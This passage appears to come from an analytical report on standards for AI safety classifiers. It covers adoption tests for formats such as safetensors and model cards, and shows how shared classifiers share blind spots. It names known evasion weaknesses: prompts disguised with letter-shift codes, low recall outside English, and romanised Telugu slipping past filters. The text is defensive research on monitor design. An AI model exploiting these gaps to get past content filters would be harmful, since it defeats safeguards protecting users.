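The fifth test needs care because a reference can be vague or non-binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, does not require any of the five mechanisms in the table below. Its safety chapter names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gives filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard but leaves the choice of classifier and categories to the developer. The code's transparency chapter has its own documentation form, which overlaps with a model card. The AI Act mentions model cards by name, but only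 in a recital, which explains the law and doesn't impose duties. The recital encourages developers of open-source components to use model cards.

| | Independent versions | Outside tests | Default use | Survived its originator's exit | Law or purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Yes. Apple's MLX library, for example, has its own code for the format | Yes, a public audit | Yes, on Hugging Face | Partly. The Linux Foundation owns it, but Hugging Face staff lead it | No |
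| Model cards | Yes, many developers write them | Partly. Researchers have checked what they include more than whether it is true | Yes, on Hugging Face, often with sections missing | Yes. They began at Google, and two of their main authors soon left | Encouraged in a recital of the AI Act |
| MLCommons categories | Yes, but in different versions | Partly | Only in some tools, such as Llama Guard | Not yet tested | No, though two formal standards cite the benchmark |
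| gpt-oss-safeguard | Partly. Other classifiers read written policies but may interpret them differently | Yes, with poor results on complex policies | No | Not yet tested | No |
| SAFE | No | No | No | Not yet tested, since only the draft's host has changed | No |

Safetensors and model cards are both standards, although neither has much legal backing. The safetensors standard guarantees more, because a program can reject a badly formed file, while a model card with an empty limitations section still counts as a model card.

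The MLCommons categories are a shared vocabulary with one major adopter, Meta. If Meta stops updating Llama Guard and other developers keep using the categories, the case for calling them a standard will be much stronger. SAFE is still a draft. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is better described as a product that others are free to use. The practice of giving a classifier a written policy looks closer to becoming a standard than the model does, because Zentropi and Mistral have released classifiers that work the same way.

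Legal references could later make a large difference to adoption. METR (2025) published a template for a company's safety framework, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code and free to copy. Companies that fill in the same template will describe their risks and safeguards under the same headings. If the next version of the code named a hazard list or a reporting format, companies would have a reason to adopt that list or format that no voluntary steward can provide.

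A standard can pass these tests and still work poorly. A few years ago, Perspective would have done well on the first three. Benchmarks used it by default, dozens of papers tested it, and other developers trained classifiers on its data. When researchers used it to find political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score was at most 0.33 out of 1 at any threshold. It had also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

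### Shared errors

When many systems adopt the same classifier, even a good one, they all miss the same violations. Suppose a harmful message has to get past three classifiers, each of which misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of violations. If they are copies of one classifier, all three miss the same 10%.

Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, and a small shared weakness is enough to lose most of the benefit. Suppose that of 10,000 violations, 500 are written in a style that none of the three classifiers can handle. Each classifier also independently misses 500 of the other 9,500.

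| | Violations all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 |
| Half of each classifier's misses in common | 501 |
| Three copies of one classifier | 1,000 |

Any two of the classifiers in the middle row would seem quite different if someone compared their mistakes, yet together they miss 50 times as many violations as independent ones would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a realistic example of a shared weakness. If an input classifier can't read Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either. Multiplying their error rates in English would make the combination look much safer than it is for Indian users.

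Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from language models that answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying classifiers from three suppliers may give less protection than it appears to.

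*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.391. The study converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. If r stayed the same, 100 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, but we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent.

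A majority vote can't correct a mistake most voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting couldn't identify which one.

Models sometimes make different errors, however. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) asked five models to find signs of an attack in computer records. In one comparison, they produced 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model, so requiring two models to agree would have removed the other 36. A computer's records contain thousands of harmless events that a model could flag by mistake, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, often including one designed to be tempting.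 Safety classifiers seem more likely to share errors, as models do on multiple-choice questions, because they give only two answers and attackers look for messages that many of them miss.

Some direct evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues found that existing safety classifiers were vulnerable to prompts disguised with simple codes, such as shifting each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. An attacker who learns that trick can try it on many services. Languages other than English are another likely weakness. In Meta's own test of Llama Guard 4 on responses in seven of them, average recall was only 43%. If every service in those languages relied on it alone, they could all miss the same 57% of violations.

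Sharing a classifier also means sharing its false alarms. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. If one forum used it, the writer could go to another, but if every forum did, he might be unable to post the sentence anywhere. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated hiring. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants independently at random, the share would have been about 0.3%.

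Economists and philosophers disagree about how much this should worry us. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one for each of them separately. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, concluded that the danger is smaller than critics suppose and doubted that sharing an algorithm makes anyone more likely to be excluded everywhere. A practical advantage of a widely used classifier is that correcting a fault once can help every service that installs the update. Jigsaw published its error about gay men and ran a public competition on the problem.

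For safety classifiers, it is probably best to standardise the interfaces and let the classifiers differ. A common output format such as any-guardrail's makes it easy to run two classifiers with different weaknesses. But if three independent classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, a service that blocks anything flagged by at least one of them will block 5.9% of harmless messages. Requiring two flags lowers that to about 0.1%, but raises the share of violations missed from 0.1% to 2.8%.

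A service that wants a second classifier should choose one that catches the violations its first one misses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement, as kappa, of 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a classifier from academic researchers, but only 0.30 between Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard. A service already running Qwen3Guard might therefore learn more by adding Llama Guard, though some of the difference will reflect Meta's policy. The service can check this on its own messages. Suppose its present classifier misses 50 of 500 known violations. One candidate has 92% recall overall but catches only ten of those 50, while another has 85% recall and catches 30. If their false alarms are similar, the second is the better addition, even though an ordinary benchmark would rank it lower.
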